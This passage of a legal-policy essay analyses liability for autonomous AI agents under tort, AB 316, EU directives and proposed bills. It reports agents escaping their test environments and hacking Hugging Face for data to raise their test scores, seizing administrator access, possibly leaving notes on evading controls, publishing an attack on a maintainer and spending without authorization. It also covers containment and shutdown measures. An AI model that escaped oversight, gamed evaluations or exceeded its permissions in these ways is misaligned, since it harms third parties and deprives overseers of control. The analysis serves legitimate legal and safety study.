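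Yao uses the same area of law to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Someone who tells an agent to book a class chooses the goal but not the method, and a person who hires help on those terms has usually hired an independent contractor. Clients generally aren't liable for a contractor's wrongful methods. Yao would therefore usually excuse the user and hold liable the company that gave the agent dangerous abilities without enough limits.

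To decide who pays, Yao sorts an agent's actions into tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift:

- In tool use, a person controls each step, as with a calculator or a search engine, and the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply.
- In joint planning, either a person sets the goal and the agent works out how to reach it, or the AI recommends a course of action and a person carries it out.
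- In autonomous drift, the agent pursues something nobody asked for, or takes a step that has no recorded connection to the user's goal.

A court would use the agent's log to classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident. It would look for a human goal and a chain of steps from that goal to the harm. It would also check whether the agent's permissions covered the harmful step, and whether the step was risky enough to need the user's confirmation, for example because it affected a third party or could not be undone.

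If the agent took someone off the waiting list to make room for its user, the removal served the user's goal and counts as joint planning. The user would probably owe nothing, but the agent's developer or deployer might have to pay, because the agent harmed a stranger without asking first. If the agent already had the place and removed the other person for no reason connected with the booking, the removal was drift. Yao compares this to what courts call a "frolic", in which an employee abandons the job to do something else and the employer is no longer liable. The user would again owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for selling a product that could drift in this way.

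The employment analogy doesn't fully support the last step of that argument. When an employee goes on a frolic, the injured person can still sue the employee, but nobody can sue the agent, so Yao relies on products liability to find someone who can pay. Yao calls that liability strict, but the claim is about the agent's design, and Herbosch says design claims commonly rest on a comparison of risks and benefits, which is close to negligence. If courts use that comparison, a developer with good safeguards may not have to pay for drift either.

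Whether users are bound by a deal their AI agent makes can depend on the choice of analogy, as an incident that Yao takes from *The New York Times* shows. A man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Ayres and Balkin hold that people can't escape a contract by objecting that they didn't know what their agent was doing, and they cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form contracts that no person has reviewed. Yao thinks a general request for help with access shouldn't authorize a five-figure commitment. Users have a reason to give their agents less freedom if they are bound by such deals, while developers have a reason to add spending limits and confirmation screens if users aren't bound.

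Yao treats knowingly granting an agent autonomy as a possible fault. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had allowed it to find bugs, propose changes and write blog posts, and had not read the post before the agent published it. According to Yao, the operator's liability depends on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and whether there were warning signs. The developer may also be liable if the software allowed such posts without review.

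The same framework gives developers a reason to prefer systems that only advise, as long as those systems disclose their uncertainty. Yao's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A developer may be liable for negligent misrepresentation if its system presents invented cases as real. If the system labels them as unverified and tells lawyers to check them, most of the fault shifts to lawyers who don't. Scientist AI would attach a probability to every answer, which is similar to the information Yao wants developers to provide.

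Yao's proposed standard of care for agents requires confirmation before high-risk actions, visible uncertainty, regular checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. A missing log would count against the company that should have kept it. Yao hasn't tested the framework against decided cases and concedes that users may get into the habit of approving everything.

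### Abnormally dangerous activities

Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the gym wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. An activity qualifies under a later volume of the *Restatement* if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it isn't in common use. The plaintiff also has to show that the harm came from the risk that makes the activity dangerous.

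The gym would almost certainly lose because it suffered no physical harm and booking a fitness class isn't dangerous. It could instead describe the activity as releasing software that can break into computers, which sounds more like blasting. But the test covers only the risk that remains when everyone, including the gym, takes care, and fixing the flaws in its booking software would make the gym much harder to break into.

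Someone injured after an agent shut down a hospital's computers would have a better case. Weil argues that courts can and should treat building powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands as abnormally dangerous. Calo told Axios that judges who consider AI useful to society probably wouldn't go that far under current law. Calo's prediction seems safer, because Weil's approach would require judges to put a product that many of them may use at work in the same legal category as dynamite.

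Nelson told Tucker that AI companies might resemble a tiger owner who is responsible for harm because he put no lock on the cage. This describes negligence, but tiger owners are the standard example of strict liability, which makes them pay even if the cage was locked. AI companies would much prefer a negligence rule, because good precautions would then be a defense.

Weil's argument becomes stronger the more often careful developers lose control of their agents. According to Tucker, OpenAI called a break-in by one of its models "unexpected" and "unprecedented". That description supports a company's claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, but it also supports a plaintiff's claim that reasonable care doesn't make the activity safe.

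These writers all think that harm can be compensated without an entirely new body of law. *Law Proofing the Future* makes the broadest case for existing law. It argues that general principles applied case by case are safer, because lawmakers can't predict how a technology will develop and large companies tend to shape the rules written for them. Herbosch agrees that existing doctrine is adequate if courts adjust it, but he limits this claim to present-day agents and accepts that rapid progress might require deeper reform. He wrote in December 2025, before the break-ins that several AI companies disclosed in 2026. Weil also relies on an old doctrine, but differs from the others mainly in wanting developers to pay for harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent.

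### California's AB 316

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added a section to the state's Civil Code on lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, so the rule applies to chatbots as well as agents.

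The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) mentions no defendant who had won with this defense. Its example of a failed attempt is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount for bereaved travelers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.

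Plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their case. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet feared that California's AB 316 would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how the AI behaved. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) describes September 2025 amendments that met this concern. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was partly at fault.

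In the booking case, the model's developer couldn't defend itself by saying the agent acted alone. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in, that the agent software gave the model too much access, that the user set no limits, or that the gym had left a flaw in its system. The foreseeability argument nearly restates the forbidden defense, but a court can limit it by asking a more general question. Nobody could have predicted that an agent would find this flaw in this gym's software, but a developer could well have predicted that some agents would get around obstacles by improper means. Yao credits Lior with this approach and thinks it helps establish a duty of care but doesn't settle how to divide the blame.

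AB 316 prevents companies from avoiding liability by arguing that their AI system acted autonomously. If that defense had worked, companies could have reduced their liability by giving systems more independence, and the law would have rewarded the riskier design. AB 316 does not impose greater liability for an agent than for a chatbot, and it does not make a careful company liable if it was not liable before.

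### The EU's directives

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces 1985 rules that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly includes software, and DataGuidance's *EU* cites a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) that treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so agents sold before then remain under the old rules.

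An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts may consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. Under the recitals, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm from that behavior. A European court could therefore treat an agent's unpredictability as part of the defect.

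European courts, unlike many American ones, don't require the claimant to propose an alternative design. But under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one is available, so a claimant couldn't win just by showing that a non-agentic system would have been safer.

The directive makes defects easier to prove. If the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defense may help AI developers,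 since even experts don't fully understand the technology.

Neither victim in the booking case would get compensation under the directive. Only individuals can claim, which excludes the gym. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover the loss of a place on a waiting list. A developer could be liable if its agent deleted a family's photographs, but not if it deleted an online shop's orders. Much of what agents do for businesses therefore falls outside the directive.

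A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of the remaining claims. It covered cases in which the victim has to prove fault. As Herbosch describes its central idea, if a victim proved both harm and fault, courts would have presumed that the fault caused the harm. The EU never adopted the directive, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw it. A business such as the gym would have to rely on the contract and negligence law of the country where it sued.

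## What do the lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. California later sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

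Legally, the attack is quite different from the gym booking in Australia. The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI hadn't released, so there was no customer or deployer to share the blame, and a product defect claim would hardly fit. Hugging Face had no part in the tests and no say in what the agents could do. By Shavell's reasoning, strict liability makes most sense for harm to a stranger like this. Even under negligence, Hugging Face would have better evidence than the gym, because OpenAI deliberately ran the tests without some of its usual safeguards.

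Within weeks of the attack, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve every record of it, according to Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (4 August 2026). They specifically wanted OpenAI to keep any notes an agent had left for future versions of itself on how to escape the company's controls. Such a letter costs little to comply with, but it is a sign that lawsuits may follow.

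### Why Hugging Face hasn't sued

Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). On 31 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told CNN that the companies were having "good conversations" and that OpenAI had been a good partner before the attack. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought Delangue was hinting that Hugging Face was too small to fight a leading AI developer in court. As of early December, neither company had announced any payment.

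The share of harm that OpenAI has paid for, called q in the earlier formula, therefore appears to be zero so far, even though the victim is a well-known company that knows who attacked it. A small business that can't tell whose agent broke into its systems is even less likely to collect.

A private settlement could still be expensive for OpenAI. But companies often keep the terms secret, and a settlement sets no legal precedent, so other developers might learn little about what an attack like this costs.

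### The nonprofit's suit

On 29 September, a New York nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI's business and the foundation behind it in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said LASST sued because Hugging Face was doing nothing.

The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Plaintiffs can use it to enforce other laws, and LASST is using it to enforce the state's anti-hacking statute. LASST alleges that OpenAI turned off protections against hacking during the tests and gave the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that about 700 agents allegedly joined the attack to get data that would improve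 their test scores.

The anti-hacking statute covers people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission, which raises the same difficulty as the federal hacking law did in the gym case. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew about the access or willfully ignored it (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint also relies on the agents' written reasoning. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes a passage in which agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If a court treated that reasoning as OpenAI's own knowledge, developers would be exposed to many more claims over what their agents do. If it instead required a human employee to have known, the statute would be nearly useless when agents act in ways their developers did not expect.

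LASST also cites AB 316, the California law that stops defendants from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. The law may not help LASST much, because it doesn't remove the need to prove knowledge and it covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". The agents hacked Hugging Face, while LASST's own claimed injury is that its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others about the attack.

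LASST is seeking its legal fees and an injunction that would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, either directly or through its agents. It isn't seeking damages. OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit".

### California's suit

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed California's suit in the same court on 16 November, against the same two OpenAI organizations. It also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, but adds a claim of public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old doctrine against conduct that interferes with the public's rights, such as blocking a road or polluting a river.

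California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an insecure environment, and that it ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising strict control over such tests. OpenAI allegedly told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas mostly with material already public. The complaint also lists other targets, including the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

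OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". It pointed to the technical report it had published, the independent report it had commissioned, and its strengthening of safeguards since.

If the state is right that the attack was entirely foreseeable, better safeguards would probably have prevented it, and OpenAI can meet its obligations by adding them. OpenAI's reply is meant to make the company look less culpable, but if every major developer has trouble controlling its agents, some of the harm may be residual harm, which strengthens Weil's case for strict liability.

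The nuisance claim could, in principle, let a court consider that residual harm. Courts decide whether an interference with the public is unreasonable partly by weighing the harm an activity does against its usefulness. In doing so, they come closer than they usually do in negligence cases to deciding whether the activity should go on at all. In its complaint, the state also objects that the public has to pay to protect itself from AI companies' experiments, which is much the same objection that economists make to harm to outsiders. However, the state is challenging testing without adequate safeguards. It praises AI's potential in medicine and science, and says companies can achieve it by developing these systems safely.

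No court appears to have ruled on either suit as of early December 2026. Neither is an ordinary claim for damages by the victim, so neither is likely to settle whether OpenAI would be strictly liable to Hugging Face or what it would owe for negligence.

The plaintiffs in two other cases ask for more. On 28 September, in a suit it had brought in June, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack, and LASST's founder is one of the plaintiffs' lawyers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier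 AI* (2026), the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include developing superintelligence and having AI systems improve themselves. A freeze defined by capability could also stop development of a very capable non-agentic system such as Scientist AI.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT when California filed. Those states allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia, none of which requires an autonomous agent.

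### What the remedies could cost

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, and the court imposes the full penalty on two defendants, for a combined $5,000 per violation.

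| What counts as one violation | Assumed number | Total penalties | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 | 0.0008% |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $3.5 million | 0.007% |
| Each misled customer (low count) | 100,000 | $500 million | 1% |
| Each misled customer (high count) | 1 million | $5 billion | 10% |

*The revenue and the numbers of misled customers are invented. The other counts come from allegations in the two complaints.*

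The developer would earn enough in about four minutes to pay the smallest of these penalties. The largest would be costly, but it would punish the developer for misleading customers about safety. The cheapest way for a company to avoid that penalty is to keep building the same agents and stop saying that it tests them under strict control.

The suits may also affect how much companies disclose. LASST took much of its account from OpenAI's technical report and an independent report by the research nonprofit METR. Other developers may conclude that publishing such reports helps people sue them, as Ramakrishnan feared. But California's complaint gives developers a reason to disclose more, because it treats OpenAI's limited answers to the state's subpoenas as part of the problem.

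Restitution would return money that people lost because of OpenAI's practices. It ordinarily means giving back what a company took, so it fits customers who paid for a subscription after reading misleading promises better than it fits Hugging Face, which mainly had to clean up after a break-in. If a court ordered refunds only for misleading promises, the amount would depend on sales rather than on the harm agents do, so the refunds would give OpenAI little reason to make its agents less autonomous.

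The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from practices the state calls risky. The agents in the July attack weren't for sale, so a court would have to estimate how much unsafe testing added to the profits from later products. In the earlier comparison of three designs, the unguarded agent earned $10 million a year more than the guarded one. A developer that always had to give up that extra $10 million would gain nothing by leaving out the guardrail. But it could still earn $90 million from the guarded agent, so it would have no reason to switch to the non-agentic system, which earned $60 million.

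An injunction works differently from a penalty because a company can't simply pay and carry on. If it disobeys, the court can hold it in contempt and impose further penalties. Whitmer told Axios he hoped an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. Even a modest order could cost more than the penalties. Suppose a court required outside approval before each major training run, and this delayed a new model by a week. If that model would bring in a tenth of the developer's $50 billion annual revenue, the delay would put off about $96 million in revenue, as much as the penalties for some 19,000 violations by both defendants.

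The injunction LASST requests is narrower than that. It would mostly forbid what the anti-hacking statute already forbids, and like the statute it uses the word "knowingly", so OpenAI could argue that another unexpected escape didn't violate it. It would also let OpenAI choose how to comply. A developer could give up agents, but it would presumably try a stronger test environment first.

### What OpenAI changed

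OpenAI made several changes after the attack, most of them before California sued.

| Date in 2026 | Legal pressure | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Report of the letter from 15 attorneys general | |
| 18 August | | Slows development and pauses some training |
| September | California subpoenas OpenAI | |
| 20 September | | Pauses training again after another escape |
| 28 September | Florida asks for an injunction | Publishes guidelines for safety cases |
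| 29 September | LASST sues | |
| 23 October | | Describes offline training environments |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits sue five AI companies | |
| 16 November | California sues | |
| 18 November | | Publishes an overview of its safeguards |

OpenAI's overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from staff use to release.

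In Bengio and colleagues' terms, these changes reduce the agents' affordances during training but don't change their goals or intelligence. They also apply mainly inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that research settings differ from those in which customers use released models, so removing internet access during training doesn't remove it from the agents OpenAI sells. OpenAI used its strongest models as agents to look for weaknesses in the new environment, and then resumed training. It has responded to the attack by containing its agents more tightly, and has shown no sign of replacing them with non-agentic systems.

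It is hard to say how much of this was due to legal risk. OpenAI described the offline environments more than three weeks before California sued, so that suit can't explain them. The August pause also came before either suit, but it came two weeks after the attorneys general's letter was reported, and by then OpenAI's lawyers could hardly have ignored the risk of being sued. Expecting a request for an injunction would also give OpenAI a reason to fix the problem visibly, because LASST's case depends partly on showing that the agents are likely to escape again.

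OpenAI gave other reasons. Its August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model might cross the company's own threshold for critical hacking ability. A containment failure explains the September pause even more directly. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on 20 September, and the mechanism for shutting it down failed. Any company in that position would want a faster and more reliable shutdown.

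Pressure also came from inside the industry. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links OpenAI's more cautious position in September to resignations and public warnings from former researchers. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was short of computing power, which would have given it somewhat less to lose by slowing down.

Legal risk may have had more influence on what OpenAI put in writing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Such documents could help OpenAI show that it took reasonable care, but they could also help a plaintiff if OpenAI didn't follow them. California already alleges that the company broke its own internal policies.

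OpenAI also had a strong reason besides lawsuits to contain its agents, because a company bears the losses from an attack on its own systems whatever the liability rule. California's complaint describes an incident in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI. Stanciuc reported that these included the system that stores the company's passwords and keys.

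## Which proposed rules would charge developers more for autonomy?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI kept its agents and contained them more tightly, which is roughly what existing law encourages. A legislature could go further and make a developer's liability depend on how autonomous its system is. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wants companies to build Tool AI, has made the most direct proposal of this kind.

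Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the worst risks come from systems that combine autonomy, generality (the range of tasks a system can handle) and intelligence (how well it handles them). Under the proposal, companies that create or operate a system strong in all three would be strictly liable for any harm it causes. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full damages from any one of the companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would also be personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

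A safe harbor would return developers to ordinary fault-based liability if they show that their system lacks one of the three properties. The system would have to be weak (roughly, worse than human experts at its intended tasks), narrow (built for a fixed and limited set of tasks) or passive (barely able to take actions or finish complex tasks without direct human control). Systems that use relatively little computing power or have a guarantee of negligible harm would also qualify. For most of these claims, the developer would write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and a government agency or accredited auditor would have to approve it.

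### Four systems under Aguirre's rule

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Default liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier agent | High | High | High | Strict |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High at driving | Fault-based |
| Limited personal assistant | High | High | Low | Fault-based |
| Scientist AI | Low | High | High | Fault-based, if it counts as passive |

Aguirre gives the car and the assistant, both autonomous, as examples of systems that would avoid strict liability, although the car would still have to comply with existing vehicle regulation. Developers would face strict liability for an autonomous system only if it were also general and highly capable, so the developer of a frontier agent could avoid it by giving up any one of the three properties.

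In the earlier comparison of three designs, the guarded agent nets $78 million under strict liability. A safe harbor would raise the non-agentic system's net from $55 million to $60 million, because a careful developer would no longer pay for its $5 million of harm. The agent's lead would shrink from $23 million to $18 million, and the developer would switch to the non-agentic system once the agent's expected harm exceeded $30 million instead of $35 million. A safe harbor can't be worth more than the liability it removes, which is small for a fairly harmless system, so most of the pressure to switch would have to come from strict liability on the agent.

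That pressure might instead lead the developer to limit its guarded agent to repairing websites. Suppose this cut the profit from 90 to 80. If the agent counted as narrow and the developer took reasonable care, it would net 80, more than it would from either the general agent or the non-agentic system. The developer could also try to prove that the guarded agent's expected harm is negligible, perhaps by using Scientist AI as the guardrail. Aguirre would be content with either outcome, since his aim is to stop companies from combining all three properties, and narrow agents fit his idea of Tool AI.

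### When does a passive model become an agent?

Scientist AI's place in the table depends on what counts as passive. A developer could sell a model without tools, claim the safe harbor, and leave other companies to write the software that turns it into an agent. Aguirre addresses this by requiring a passive system to stay very limited "even under modest modification" and by counting a system as highly autonomous if someone can easily make it carry out long tasks with little supervision.

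This closes the loophole, but it also excludes most of the non-agentic systems that companies could sell today, because any competent programmer can turn an ordinary frontier model into an agent by adding tools. In March 2025, Aguirre could list GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy. A current model sold in the same form would probably fail the test, and its developer would then be strictly liable with or without the tools. Leaving out the tools would save the developer money only to the extent that it reduced harm.

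Scientist AI, trained to have no goals, has a better claim, but other software could still turn its answers into actions. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with a limited ability to plan, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Such an oracle would be much less useful, because it would avoid telling the engineer at the online shop how to fix the login page.

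How the developer distributes the model matters too. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for software that queries it in a loop and cut off access, but one that publishes the model for anyone to download can't. Aguirre would have regulators assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. He leaves companies, nonprofits and government agencies to work out standards for terms such as "passive", and how the rules apply would depend heavily on how much modification they considered modest.

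Aguirre doesn't think liability can replace regulation. He calls it "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risk to the public, and favors it now mainly because lawmakers could clarify liability faster than they could set up a regulator. A licensing system based on the same three properties would come later. If a system was strong in two of them, as Scientist AI is, its developer would register before training it and would need independent audits and official approval before releasing it. If a system was strong in all three, its developer would need permission to train it at all. Governments would ban training and operation above a fixed amount of computing power, whatever the system's design, until they agreed internationally to lift the limit.

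### Two model bills for the states

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Aguirre is affiliated with, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. Neither uses his three-property test.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. The bill applies to general-purpose models capable of causing harm on that scale, and to developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. A version of Scientist AI that powerful would face the same rule as an agent, so its developer would pay less only if the system caused fewer catastrophes.

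The bill also exempts independent companies that build someone else's model into an agent. Suppose a utility gives a model unsupervised control of a power grid and causes a serious blackout. The bill would hold the model's developer liable, while the utility could be liable only under other laws. Developers couldn't avoid liability by leaving customers to supply the tools, but the customers who chose the autonomy would have less reason to limit it. A developer might respond by forbidding such uses in its contracts or by refusing to sell to the utility.

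The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) comes closer to charging developers more for autonomy. Under the bill, a court deciding whether a model is defective would consider whether its controls suit its level of autonomy. For a model that works interactively with a person, the bill mentions approval of each action or output. A model that works under supervision should allow people to monitor it live and intervene. One that works alone within a bounded area needs limits set in advance, continued monitoring and a way to halt it.

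Under this bill, a control that people can't realistically use doesn't protect the developer. Yao worried that users would habitually approve everything, and a court could treat an approval button that staff press hundreds of times a day as no control at all. Developers of autonomous agents would then have to pay for controls that work. A system that only gives advice needs fewer controls, which gives it some advantage. But a developer that built good controls could still sell the agent, much as it could under a negligence rule.

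### Catastrophes too large to pay for

In the earlier example, a developer with $5 billion ignored most of the loss from a possible $30 billion disaster because it could never pay that much. Weil and Trout both want developers to consider more of such a loss, but they disagree about how much.

Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be so large that no court could make the developer pay for it afterwards. He would therefore have courts charge developers for that risk before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident of a kind that could have become one.

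Suppose an agent escapes its controls and does $10 million of damage, and the evidence suggests that deploying it carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million. If a developer that takes such a risk can expect one smaller accident, the court would add $100 million to the $10 million. If it can expect five, the court would add $20 million each time.

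This would extend punitive damages well beyond the especially bad conduct for which American courts now award them. The Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory award will rarely be constitutional, and the $100 million punitive award in this example is exactly ten times the compensatory one. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

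Weil's rule would probably cost developers of agents the most, though it doesn't single out autonomy. An agent's escape from its controls is evidence of a much larger danger, which a chatbot's badly drafted contract usually isn't.

Trout proposes a rule, modeled on nuclear power, for catastrophes that insurers could still cover. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers would cap this liability well above what developers could pay from their own funds, and developers would have to carry insurance. Trout accepts a cap because premiums would otherwise be prohibitive, and would have the government cover risks that no insurer could bear.

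The cap can determine which system a developer sells. Suppose the guarded agent has that one-in-10,000 risk of a $1 trillion disaster every year, the non-agentic system has no such risk, and ordinary accidents remain under negligence. With a cap of $200 billion, the developer's expected cost for the disaster is $20 million a year. It nets $70 million from the agent and would net $60 million from the non-agentic system, so it sells the agent. If it had to pay for the whole risk in advance, as Weil wants, the expected cost would be $100 million and the agent would lose money.

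Trout considers agents arguably the greatest concern, but his proposal would trigger liability based on the size of the event, whatever kind of system caused it. Like Aguirre, Trout doesn't think liability can fully replace regulation.

### The stick, the carrot and the net

Most agent accidents will be much smaller than catastrophes. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, covers only these everyday harms and compares three ways to deal with them. The stick is ordinary liability, the carrot is immunity in return for safety measures, and the net is a fund that compensates victims regardless of fault.

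One of Haykel's examples shows a weakness in using liability to deter autonomy. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite a safeguard meant to prevent unapproved purchases. The reporter had logged the agent into a grocery account that gave it access to his payment details, so OpenAI could have argued that he was partly to blame.

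In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a negligence plaintiff who is even 1 percent at fault cannot recover damages. Another 33 states bar plaintiffs who bear about half the fault or more, and 12 reduce damages in proportion to the plaintiff's fault. These rules could favor autonomy, because the more freedom a user gives an agent, the easier it is for the developer to blame the user. Haykel wants states to adapt the rules to agents. He also suggests presuming the developer liable if its agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practices. The developer could rebut that presumption by showing that it met the applicable standards or, where none exist, took reasonable precautions.

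Haykel discusses two bills from 2025 that would offer developers legal protection as an incentive. California's SB 813 would let private organizations certify developers, who would then have a defense against claims for injury and property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors their systems make when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use them. In return, developers would have to publish detailed documentation, and the professionals would be responsible for the results. The RISE Act suits systems that give advice, because it relies on a professional to judge the output. But the protection depends on who uses the system, so an AI agent used by a lawyer might also qualify.

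Immunity is also worth more to the developer of a riskier product. In the comparison of three designs under strict liability, immunity would save the developer 12 on the guarded agent and 5 on the non-agentic system, so the agent's lead would grow from 23 to 30. Such an incentive would favor non-agentic systems only if developers had to earn it by limiting what their systems can do, as in Aguirre's proposal.

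According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), a more recent proposal, Illinois's SB 3444, would limit developers' liability for events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and must not have acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill could therefore protect a careless developer from liability for harm on much the same scale as the harm that would trigger strict liability under the Future of Life Institute's bill.

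A compensation fund for accidents caused by AI agents would help victims who can't prove fault. Haykel points to the federal vaccine injury program, which has paid out more than $4 billion since the 1980s. He warns that a similar fund for agents could weaken developers' incentive to take care, because contributions from the whole industry would pay for each company's accidents. If joining were voluntary, the safest developers might stay out. There is also too little data to set fair contributions, so he proposes a federal incident-reporting system and trials in limited areas, such as financial agents.

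The effect of such a fund on design would depend on how contributions were calculated. If developers paid according to how much their agents ran, the payments would work like the tax combined with negligence liability in Shavell's analysis. A flat fee for every AI company would give developers no incentive to choose non-agentic systems.

### Objections to strict liability

Critics usually object that strict liability would slow innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that two of Senator Josh Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. A commentary from the legal think tank LawAI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a system that creates more value than harm should still be profitable. That holds only if the developer collects most of the value, as the earlier example of an agent that protected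 outsiders showed.

Developers might also move somewhere with lighter rules. The Future of Life Institute's bills address this by covering harm to a state's residents wherever the developer is based. Relocating would then help only a company that kept its models out of the state or whose assets American courts couldn't reach.

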